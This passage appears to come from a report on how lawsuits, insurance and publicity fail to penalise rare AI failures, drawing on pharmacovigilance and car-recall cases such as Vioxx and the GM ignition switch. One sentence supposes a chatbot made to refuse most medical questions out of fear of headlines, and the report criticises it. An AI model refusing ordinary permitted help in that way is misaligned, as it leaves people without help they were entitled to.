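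Courts have mostly not yet ruled on causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that it will depend on the facts of each case. A jury in the Wan case would have to consider whether she would have stopped her medication without ChatGPT's schedule. OpenAI cautioned in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

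The Stein-Erik Soelberg case shows how specific these questions can be. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. Both estates sued. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed the suit by Soelberg's estate to continue alongside the one by Adams's estate. Seeborg reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's, but did not answer either question.

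Some harms may not qualify for product liability. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a gambling case described in Mondaq's article, a court dismissed claims about addiction because New York law required a physical injury. A similar rule would bar product liability claims over an AI failure that ruined someone's finances or marriage, unless the victim could bring a different kind of claim.

Lawsuits can also reveal what a developer knew. On 3 December 2026, a judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed one name and instructions for making weapons to be removed from the plaintiffs' complaints, but ordered the rest to be published. Other victims may recognise their own experience in such documents, which would make them more likely to sue.

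A lawsuit can take longer than the model stays in use. Raine and Wan both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, before any court had decided whether it was defective. Once a model is withdrawn, damages can only make the developer more careful with the next one, and only to the extent that it expects similar claims.

### Losses larger than the developer

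Even a plaintiff who wins can't collect more than the developer owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analysed how this limit affects companies and people who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, it has nothing more to lose, so the excess gives it no further reason to be careful.

If a failure would cause $100 billion of harm and the developer could pay only $1 billion, a developer under strict liability would act as though the harm were $1 billion. In the pricing example, safety spending rises with the square root of the loss the developer expects to bear, so the developer would spend a tenth of the right amount and the failure would be ten times as likely. Buyers who perceive 1% of the risk have the same effect on the developer's spending.

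Negligence liability works better for companies that could pay a substantial part of the loss, since they can protect all their assets by meeting the required standard of care. In the pricing example, compliance is worthwhile for any company with assets worth at least a quarter of the potential loss. A developer with $1 billion in assets facing a potential $100 billion loss would still find it cheaper to ignore the standard.

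Developers reach this limit at very different points. At $900 per failure, 1.25 million failures a year would cost about $1.1 billion in damages, which a leading developer could probably afford. A start-up with $50 million would run out of money after about 16 awards of $3 million. It could sell a dangerous product cheaply because other people would bear most of the losses it caused.

Such a company also has little reason to buy liability insurance, since most of each premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. Lawmakers can require cover, as they do for drivers. This would turn part of a distant loss into a yearly bill, if an insurer is willing to sell the cover.

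### How insurers could price rare failures

An insurer can learn from the claims of many clients. The firm in the earlier example has 10,000 employees and about ten one-in-a-million failures a year. If injured people claimed against the firm instead of the developer, it would pay $3 million about once in 320 years, given the probabilities used above. It could therefore learn almost nothing about this risk from its own history.

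An insurer with 10,000 such clients would expect about 31 payouts a year, totaling $94 million. It could charge each firm $9,360 a year plus a share of its own costs. If claims showed that a rival model failed a tenth as often, a firm that switched would save about $8,400 a year. The firm would see the price of a failure it had never experienced, and the safer developer could advertise the lower premium.

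However, that premium reflects what courts make firms pay, not how much harm the failures do. If victims don't notice a failure or can't prove it, the insurer has no claim to count. In the example, the premium covers $900 of a $10,000 loss, and better insurance can't make up the other $9,100.

Pooling also depends on clients having accidents at different times. Fires usually do not burn down 10,000 offices in the same week. But if all 10,000 firms use the same model, a bad update could cause a *correlated failure*, one that affects many users at once because they share that model. If the update made failures 100 times as common for a year, the insurer would owe $9.4 billion after collecting about $94 million. It would therefore have to limit its total exposure, hold much more capital, or exclude the risk.

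Insurers have started to exclude harm from generative AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses on 1 January 2026, according to scenarica, which argues that insurers acted before the courts. The clauses let an insurer remove injuries arising from generative AI from a general liability policy. A firm can learn from an exclusion that the risk exists, but not which model is safer or how much the risk is worth.

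In 2025, Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to offer policies for losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. A single mistake wouldn't be enough for a payout, but a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could be. This protects a firm against a decline in average reliability, but a fault that occurs once in a million interactions would leave the measured accuracy at 95%.

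The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to the AIUC-1 standard, which requires independent tests of AI agents. Insurers can use such tests to reduce risk before there are any claims, much as they might require fire doors. But the tests can't supply the missing data on losses from one-in-a-million faults, and testers would need millions of trials to rule those faults out.

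Claims data will accumulate slowly because lawsuits take years. An insurer that waits for final judgments will learn how to price a model's risk only after people have stopped using the model. It could learn sooner by requiring clients to keep records and report incidents that never become claims, but clients who fear a higher premium would have a reason to underreport them.

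## Publicity and which rare failures cost their makers

A screenshot of a rare failure can damage an AI developer's reputation within hours, while an insurer needs years of claims to price that kind of failure. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The answer spread on social media, and within days millions of people had seen it or read about it.

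A popular screenshot of a rare AI failure fixes two weaknesses in buyer feedback, because somebody has recognised the failure and other buyers hear about it. Hardly any of those buyers would have come across it themselves.

The screenshot doesn't show how often such errors occur, though. Google said afterwards that it had found content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries that produced an overview, and that many of the circulating screenshots were fakes. But bad cooking advice doesn't necessarily break a content policy, so even this unusually specific figure didn't measure how often the summaries were absurd.

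### The average penalty per failure

The average penalty per failure is the chance that the failure becomes public multiplied by the developer's loss if it does. If one failure in 10,000 becomes a scandal that costs the developer $50 million, the average penalty is $5,000 per failure. That is 500 times the harm if each failure does $10 of harm, but one-twentieth of the harm if each does $100,000.

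In the earlier pricing example, safety spending rises with the square root of the loss the developer expects from each failure. If publicity were its only incentive, the developer would spend about 22 times the right amount on preventing the $10 failure and less than a quarter of the right amount on preventing the $100,000 one, which would then happen about 4.5 times as often as it should.

This calculation treats every occurrence as a separate chance of a scandal. In the running example, 1.25 million occurrences a year would bring the developer 125 scandals about the same fault. But the press loses interest once a fault is well known. If each fault can cause only one $50 million scandal a year, the average penalty is $40 per occurrence rather than $5,000.

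The developer then gains little from making the fault rarer unless it nearly eliminates the fault. Cutting occurrences from 1.25 million to 125,000 would prevent 90% of the harm, but at least one of the remaining cases would almost certainly become public. The developer would have to get down to about 1,000 occurrences a year to reduce the chance of a scandal to 10%.

Popular products are also more likely to have a scandal. A rival with 120,000 users and ten times the failure rate would put each user at ten times the risk, but it would have 1,250 failures a year and only a 12% chance of a scandal.

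### Bard, Cruise, AI Overviews and Grok

The penalties in five well-known cases bear little relation to the harm.

| Case | Harm | Reach | Loss | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, February 2023 | A wrong fact about a telescope | An advertisement and worldwide news | Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion in a day | Shares above their earlier level by May |
| Cruise, October 2023 | A pedestrian seriously injured | Worldwide news | Permits suspended, 950 vehicles recalled | Owner stopped funding the service in 2024 |
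| AI Overviews, May 2024 | No known injuries | Screenshots seen by millions | No clear loss of users or revenue | Google restricted the feature, then expanded it |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Public posts on X | No measured loss of customers | Defence contract within a week |
| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real women and children | Public posts on X | Temporary bans in three countries | Developer restricted the feature |

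In an advertisement, Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. The headline of Bove's *A robot's $100 billion error* (2023) links the fall in Alphabet's value to this mistake. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger also blame a company event that "failed to dazzle" and worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

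Even if Bard's astronomy error explained only 1% of the $100 billion fall in Google's market value, it cost shareholders $1 billion, though it had harmed nobody. Bard wasn't yet open to the public, so only investors were reacting, and they were probably less concerned about astronomy than about whether Google could compete. The later recovery doesn't show that they forgave the mistake, since technology shares in general rose that spring.

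With Cruise, the main reaction came from regulators. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars and accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, so it is unclear whether passengers would have kept using it.

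*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have occurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash doesn't account for the whole loss. Some of the penalty was for how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash.

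The scandal over AI Overviews seems to have done Google very little harm. Google reported 2 billion monthly users of the feature by July 2025. But people who search on Google see these summaries by default, so the number is weak evidence that they trust them.

xAI's Grok often replies in public on the social network X, where anyone can see its failures. In July 2025, after a change to its instructions, it praised Hitler. xAI apologised and deleted posts. Six days after the posts appeared, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three other developers.

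In January 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The users got what they asked for and the victims were third parties, so lost sales were unlikely to make xAI fix the problem. That month, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Governments applied most of the pressure. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

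### What happens to share prices

Economists use *event studies* to try to measure what a typical scandal costs a company, which a few famous cases can't show. They estimate the return the company's shares would normally have had around the date of some news, and treat the difference between that and the actual return as the effect of the news. Multiplying that difference by the company's market value gives the loss to shareholders, which includes everything investors expect to follow, from lost sales to fines and lawsuits.

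Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that recalls cost shareholders of American carmakers much more than the direct expense. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, report that Jarrell and Peltzman put the loss from major recalls at nearly seven times the direct costs. This ratio compares the shareholders' loss with the company's own expense. The harm to drivers could be larger or smaller than either, so a high ratio doesn't establish that the deterrent is strong.

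Marcus and Bromiley also challenged the result. They studied 119 major recalls between 1967 and 1983 and found that shares did 0.72% worse than normal over the day of the announcement and the day before it. By the eighth trading day afterwards, the loss had almost disappeared. In nearly 40% of the recalls, the shares did better than normal around the announcement. Only Chrysler, which came close to bankruptcy in the 1970s, had a statistically significant loss over the whole sample. Its shares did 1.09% worse than normal on the day of a recall, compared with 0.06% for General Motors.

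They argue that a manager who looked at a few recalls one by one might see no penalty. On 56% of the days when the Wall Street Journal reported a recall, it also published other stories about the same company, which would make the penalty even harder to spot.

The apparent recovery is uncertain, however, because returns in the sample ordinarily vary too much from day to day for ten days of data to distinguish a lasting loss of 0.7% from none. The study is better evidence that the penalty varies widely between companies than that it always vanishes.

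Later research on recalls is also mixed. *Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* examines the recall of Firestone tyres linked to Ford Explorer rollovers. Shareholders initially lost far more than the direct cost of the recall, and roughly as much as a near worst-case estimate of all the costs, including litigation. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value. But welfare in Jovanovic's model is only 26% of the best attainable level, and he recommends a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy to firms, so a company can suffer real damage to its reputation and still have too little reason to prevent defects.

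There is less evidence about AI. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost a larger share of their value, and the effect was stronger in more recent years. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. If this order holds elsewhere, investors don't penalise AI failures in proportion to how dangerous they are.

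*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04%. But the study covered only five American firms, so one or two extreme cases could account for most of the average.

Investors can also react to a risk before anything goes wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared companies' shares in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Shares in companies rated poorly for managing environmental, social and governance risks did about 4 percentage points worse than shares in those rated well. The social ratings mattered most, especially those for data privacy and security, and the gap was larger for companies with more exposure to AI. Analysts did not change their profit forecasts accordingly, but the cost of insuring against a collapse in the poorly rated companies' shares rose.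 Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had become more worried about rare disasters.

This is good evidence that investors don't always wait for a scandal to price risk. But Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies, and their ratings measure how a company manages social risks in general. An investor would still need failure rates to tell which of two AI models is safer.

### Which failures become stories

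Event studies start with failures that became public, so they can estimate the cost of a scandal but not the chance that a failure will become one. That chance depends heavily on how good a story the failure makes.

The advice to put glue on pizza was funny and easy to understand without any knowledge of AI. Other failures spread because a single sentence is enough to shock people. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues contrast this with another incident that month, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The loss of traffic threatened the outlets' revenue and press freedom, but people had no shocking sentence to share in a screenshot.

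A failure is also more likely to attract publicity if other people can reproduce it. When the same question keeps producing the same absurd answer, reporters can check it and readers can share their own versions. If the failure happens at random once in a million attempts, the next person to try will almost certainly get a sensible answer. They may then suspect that a screenshot of the failure is fake, as some are.

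A death attracts attention even if nobody can reproduce the conversation, particularly when the press can name the victim. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the death of Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, and includes the claim in court filings that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him. It puts the number of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking at around 500,000 a week, well below OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 1.2 million for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent alone. The article therefore gives readers a poor idea of how many other people may be at risk, despite its detailed account of one case.

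Private failures rarely reach the press. Someone whose marriage ended after a chatbot encouraged their suspicions may not want to publish the conversation, and may still think the chatbot was right. Losses spread across many people also make weak stories, because no individual loses enough to interest a reporter. When the cause is disputed, an editor may reasonably leave the chatbot out of the story.

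Suppose that wrong advice about a tax relief costs its recipient $2,000, and that one such answer in 100 million leads to a scandal that costs the AI's maker $50 million. The average penalty per wrong answer is 50 cents, or one four-thousandth of the harm. If newspapers reported just one more of these cases in every 10,000, the average penalty would rise above $5,000, but somebody would first have to notice that the advice was wrong.

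Company filings show a similar pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to American investors. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

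Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it, which is difficult when the victim is the public. They could not observe the costs, so some companies may have lost money without saying so. Their incidents also come from databases that rely on news coverage, so harms that nobody reported are missing. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) has the same limitation, because it measures AI risk through 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles and misses any danger the newspaper never covered. It finds that share returns reflect some kinds of AI risk but not others.

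### Penalties that are too large or too small

Publicity over-penalises some failures. A harmless mistake in an advertisement can cost shareholders a lot of money, and people who see a shocking screenshot may greatly overestimate their own risk. Companies worry about bad publicity. According to National Law Review, 38% of S&P 500 companies cite reputational risk from AI, more than cite any other AI risk.

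Too large a penalty also harms people. A developer that fears headlines or lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse most medical questions. Someone who then fails to recognise a serious symptom has no shocking answer to post, so this harm is much harder to see.

However, publicity usually penalises developers too little for the rare failures that buyers are most likely to miss: errors that look like ordinary answers, harms that users welcome, and small losses spread over many people. Even when publicity does affect sales, the developer responsible may not bear the whole loss. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) examined how buyers responded to the toy recalls of 2007. A manufacturer that recalled one type of toy did not lose disproportionately many sales of its other types, while manufacturers with no recalls were also affected.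 If people responded to a ChatGPT scandal by trusting all chatbots less, OpenAI's rivals would bear part of the loss, and OpenAI would have less reason to prevent the next failure.

Markets can penalize companies more for more serious failures. In research on meat and poultry recalls described by Food Safety News (2015), the perceived seriousness of the health risk had the largest effect on shareholders' losses, and larger recalls also cost shareholders more. Food inspectors classify the danger from a recall and publish the quantity of food involved, so investors have some idea of the severity and scale. The public rarely gets either kind of information about an AI failure.

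One good argument for tolerating an excessive penalty is that funny and dangerous failures can have the same cause. Google's advice to put glue on pizza came from an old joke on Reddit. A system that can't recognise a joke about glue might also repeat a joke about medicine as advice. If embarrassment leads the developer to fix that weakness, the publicity will protect people whose cases would never have reached the news.

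But the developer may fix only the embarrassing case. Suppose the same weakness affects 1,000 questions, and the model's answer to one of them causes a scandal. Blocking that question could take an afternoon and would stop people from reproducing the failure, but the other 999 would remain. Training the model to judge its sources better might take months, and hardly anyone outside the company would notice.

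After the pizza scandal, Google limited its use of satire, and of forum content where that could produce misleading advice, rather than only blocking the single question. OpenAI likewise withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025 rather than blocking the worst replies. In both cases, the public had found many examples of the same fault, so blocking one would not have ended the criticism. A journalist with only one screenshot can put some of the same pressure on a developer by trying reworded versions of the question after the developer announces a fix.

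## How drug and vehicle regulators detect rare harms

A fault can injure many people and still stay out of the news for years if it makes a dull story. Governments faced this problem with medicines and cars long before chatbots existed as products. A patient rarely knows whether a drug caused their illness, and a driver whose airbag fails in a crash doesn't hear about the other drivers whose airbags failed. Regulators therefore collect reports of individual harms in one place and look for patterns.

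### After a drug reaches the market

A manufacturer usually tests a new drug on a few thousand people before a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients in which no one suffers a particular injury rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the drug injures one patient in 10,000 and 10 million people take it, it will injure 1,000 of them.

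Like the household with an AI assistant, an individual doctor is unlikely to see a rare harm. One who prescribes the drug to 50 new patients a year would see the injury about once in 200 years.

Regulators therefore keep looking for rare harms after they approve a drug. Doctors and patients can report suspected harms to the regulator. In the United States they do this voluntarily, but manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not already on the drug's label. The FDA keeps the reports in a central database, and the UK collects similar reports through its Yellow Card Scheme.

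Staff then look for *signals*, combinations of a drug and an injury that turn up more often than expected. A signal doesn't prove that the drug caused the injury, so staff read the individual reports for other explanations and may arrange a study that compares people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. If the study confirms the danger, the regulator can require a warning, restrict who may take the drug, or remove it from the market.

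### The proportional reporting ratio

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple way to find signals in the Yellow Card database. The PRR is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular injury, divided by the same share for other drugs.

| | Reports that mention the injury | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
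| The drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Other drugs | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |

In this example, the PRR is 2% divided by 0.2%, or 10. If the drug were like the others, only about two of its 1,000 reports would mention the injury.

A high ratio based on one or two reports could easily be luck. Evans and his co-authors therefore required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared score of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and luck alone gives a score above 4 less than 5% of the time. The example's chi-squared score is about 148. The European Medicines Agency also uses the PRR in its database, EudraVigilance. In one study in the agency's catalogue, a signal requires at least three reports and a PRR whose 95% confidence interval has a lower end above 1. The example's interval runs from about 6 to 16.

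Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to the 15 new drugs with the most reports and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Doctors already knew about 70% of these side effects, and another 13% of the signals probably came from the illness being treated. The remaining 17%, about 82 signals, needed further investigation, a manageable five or six per drug over three years. Every drug report comes through a person who already suspected the drug, whereas classifiers that scan chatbot conversations can produce 100 false alarms for each true case.

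### What the ratio leaves out

The PRR doesn't account for how many patients took the drug. In the example, it would be 10 whether 100,000 people had taken the drug or 10 million, although the risk to each patient would be 100 times higher in the first case. A doctor therefore can't judge from the PRR whether the danger outweighs the drug's benefits.

Reports of unrelated side effects can also hide a signal. Suppose the same drug often causes a rash, and doctors send in another 9,000 reports about it. The 20 reports of the serious injury now make up 0.2% of the drug's total, so the PRR falls to 1 and the signal disappears, even though the drug is no safer.

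Most suspected drug reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that counted reactions more thoroughly than reporting systems do and checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% were missing from the reporting systems, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where 80% were missing, but not in hospitals, where 95% were.

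If 94% of injuries go unreported, the 20 reports would represent about 333 injuries. They would represent about 111 if 82% go unreported, and 1,000 if 98% do. Under-reporting distorts the PRR less than it distorts a simple count. If doctors report one reaction in 20 for every drug and every injury, both shares stay the same and so does their ratio. But reporting rates probably differ between drugs and between injuries. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that earlier research had strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A doctor who has never heard that a drug might damage the liver has less reason to report a liver problem.

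Publicity has the opposite effect. Suppose the drug doesn't cause the injury, and two of its 982 reports mention it. A newspaper then suggests a link, which prompts 18 more patients who had the injury to report it. The count rises to 20 out of 1,000 and the PRR to 10, exactly as if the drug were dangerous. Staff can check whether the reports arrived before or after the news, but they can't calculate what the PRR would have been without it.

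### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows how reports can fail even when a danger isn't particularly rare. Merck began selling it in 1999, mainly to people with arthritis, and over 80 million people worldwide eventually took it. In 2000, a trial with about 8,000 patients found that heart attacks were at least four times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial couldn't settle this because it had no placebo group. The FDA added information about the risk to the label in 2002.

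Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial compared it with a placebo in about 2,600 patients to see whether it prevented growths in the colon. Each year, about 15 in every 1,000 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 8 in every 1,000 on the placebo.

An extra seven cases per 1,000 patients a year is far more than a one-in-a-million failure, but it is hard to notice because older people with arthritis also have heart attacks without the drug. A doctor with 50 such patients on Vioxx would expect about three of these events in four years, instead of one or two without it. Few doctors would notice the difference, and they would have no particular reason to suspect a painkiller in any one patient, so even a perfectly run reporting system would miss these cases.

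A danger like this is easier to see in medical records, which include heart attacks that nobody blamed on a drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues studied 1.4 million patients of the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente who had taken Vioxx or similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

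### Records that supply the denominator

In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system that could routinely search such records, and gave the agency stronger powers to require studies and warnings after a drug is approved. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009. Insurers and healthcare companies keep their own patients' records in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same query and they send back summary results, so the agency can study many millions of people without collecting all their records.

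Suppose the records include 2 million people who took a drug and 2 million similar people who took an alternative. If 200 people in the first group and 40 in the second had a particular injury, the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. The drug is associated with eight extra injuries per 100,000 patients, which a doctor can weigh against its benefits. Publicity and doctors' suspicions matter much less here, because the injury appears in the records whenever a patient gets treatment for it.

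RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999, officials had 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated infants, and they advised doctors to stop using the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one in 10,000. The reporting system detected this rare harm within a year because such blockages are uncommon in infants and tended to occur soon after vaccination, so parents and doctors suspected the vaccine.

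The FDA used the Sentinel pilot to check a later rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. Records of about 500,000 first doses pointed to around 1.5 extra bowel blockages per 100,000 infants, or seven or eight extra cases. The estimate was uncertain because there were so few cases, but the FDA could compare it with the many hospitalizations the vaccine prevented, and RotaTeq stayed on the market.

Sentinel still depends on someone diagnosing and recording the injury. Its data often miss drugs that people buy without a prescription, and an insurer's records of a patient end when the patient changes insurer. People who take a drug may also be sicker than those who don't, which can make a harmless drug look dangerous.

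### Complaints, early warnings and recalls

Car safety regulation follows a similar sequence. In the United States, owners send complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose Office of Defects Investigation decides whether to investigate. If an investigation finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall and repair the vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses.

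Manufacturers know much more about their cars than regulators can learn from complaints. After rollovers linked to Firestone tyres, Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, which let NHTSA demand early warnings from manufacturers. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) set out the rules. NHTSA says manufacturers must submit every claim or notice that involves a death or injury, and counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (descriptions of failures in individual vehicles). They must also send copies of some field reports.

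Auditors later found that NHTSA made poor use of this information. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 each working day. One employee read them all in about half his working time. If that was four hours a day, he had about 44 seconds for each complaint. He passed about 10% of them to eight screeners who were more specialised. Owners had picked the wrong part of the car in 50% to 75% of complaints.

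The early-warning data had problems too. A car may have over 15,000 components, but manufacturers sorted their reports into 24 broad categories and largely chose the category themselves. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire". NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records, and the head of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission.

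The auditors also criticised NHTSA for running several tests for unusual trends without working out what the results would look like if no car had a defect. For example, if analysts applied a test that flags 1% of cases by chance to 5,000 combinations of model and component, it would flag about 50 even if none had a defect. Without that baseline, staff can't tell how many of their flags to take seriously.

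### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, because of a weak ignition switch. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When that happened, the engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. The recall eventually covered 2.6 million cars.

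GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He summarised his findings for the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014). *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes GM's later admissions. The table combines these two accounts with the auditors' timeline of what NHTSA received.

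| | GM | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | An engineer approves a switch that is weaker than GM's own specification | Drivers report engines that cut out on the motorway |
| 2004–05 | Engineers learn of the stalls but don't consider them a safety problem | A Cobalt owner identifies the ignition switch as the cause |
| 2006 | The same engineer approves a stronger switch and keeps the old part number | Crash investigators study a fatal crash where the key was in "accessory" |
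| 2007 | Staff start to notice crashes where airbags failed | A police report links the switch to the airbags, but a panel declines to investigate |
| 2011 | Staff see a pattern, and lawyers warn of punitive damages | The Cobalt ranks second of 22 vehicles for injury reports involving airbags |
| 2012 | Staff know that the switch can disable the airbags | Software cannot read GM's new reports |
| 2013 | An expert hired by a victim's lawyer finds that the switch had changed | Screeners see "no actionable trend" |
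| 2014 | GM recalls the cars | Staff discuss the switch defect for the first time |

GM's engineers had most of the facts about the stalls by 2005, but as Valukas explained, those who investigated did not realise that the airbags would fail when the key turned to "accessory". They therefore treated the stalls as an inconvenience and debated whether any repair was worth the money. GM rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car and made unexpected shutdowns much less common.

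Other people at GM and NHTSA then investigated the airbags without considering the stalls. The way staff sorted the reports kept the two problems apart. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that GM filed one description of the switch defect under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another under "Electrical" and a third under "Steering". NHTSA's contractors filed an Ion driver's ignition complaint under headlight switches. An analyst who searched only for airbag problems would have missed all four.

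In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper examining a fatal Cobalt crash saw that the key had been in "accessory". He searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalts that had switched off while moving. His report concluded that the key's position had probably stopped the airbags from inflating. NHTSA's own crash investigators also suggested this possible link in April, but the agency's defects office said it did not review their report. GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA in June. Two employees there reviewed it, but neither recorded his explanation.

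That September, a screener proposed an investigation into airbag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel turned it down in November. Its members thought the airbags had failed to deploy because the cars had left the road and the drivers weren't wearing seatbelts. An investigator also argued that Cobalts and Ions drew airbag complaints at about the same rate as similar cars. The screener who was supposed to keep watching the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

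The comparison with similar cars was reasonable, but it could easily miss a rare fault. Suppose every model gets about 20 airbag complaints per 100,000 cars from various causes, and the faulty switch adds three more. Chance alone often moves a count of 20 up or down by four or five, so the extra three wouldn't stand out. But hardly any car should crash with its key in "accessory", so if the investigator had counted only those crashes, two or three would have been alarming. NHTSA had the information to do this, but its staff did not know that the key's position mattered.

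The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concluded that NHTSA had ample information to identify the defect as early as 2007. In *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (Friedman, 2014), NHTSA's acting head defended the agency by saying it had examined the data several times without finding a clear enough trend. Both accounts can be right, because the counts were weak evidence in 2007 but the police report contained a specific explanation that staff could have tested on the cars.

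### The missing part number

GM's search also went wrong because the switch was changed in 2006. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who approved the stronger version, did not give it a new part number, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). GM's records therefore showed the same switch in older and newer cars. CBS News reports that one investigator noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether somebody had changed the switch. DeGiorgio said in 2009 that nobody had changed it.

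If the switch was identical in every year, it could not explain why only the older cars failed, so the investigator had good reason to look elsewhere. During a lawsuit in 2013, an expert working for the victim's lawyer took apart switches from different years and found that they weren't the same, which neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had discovered despite having far more data.

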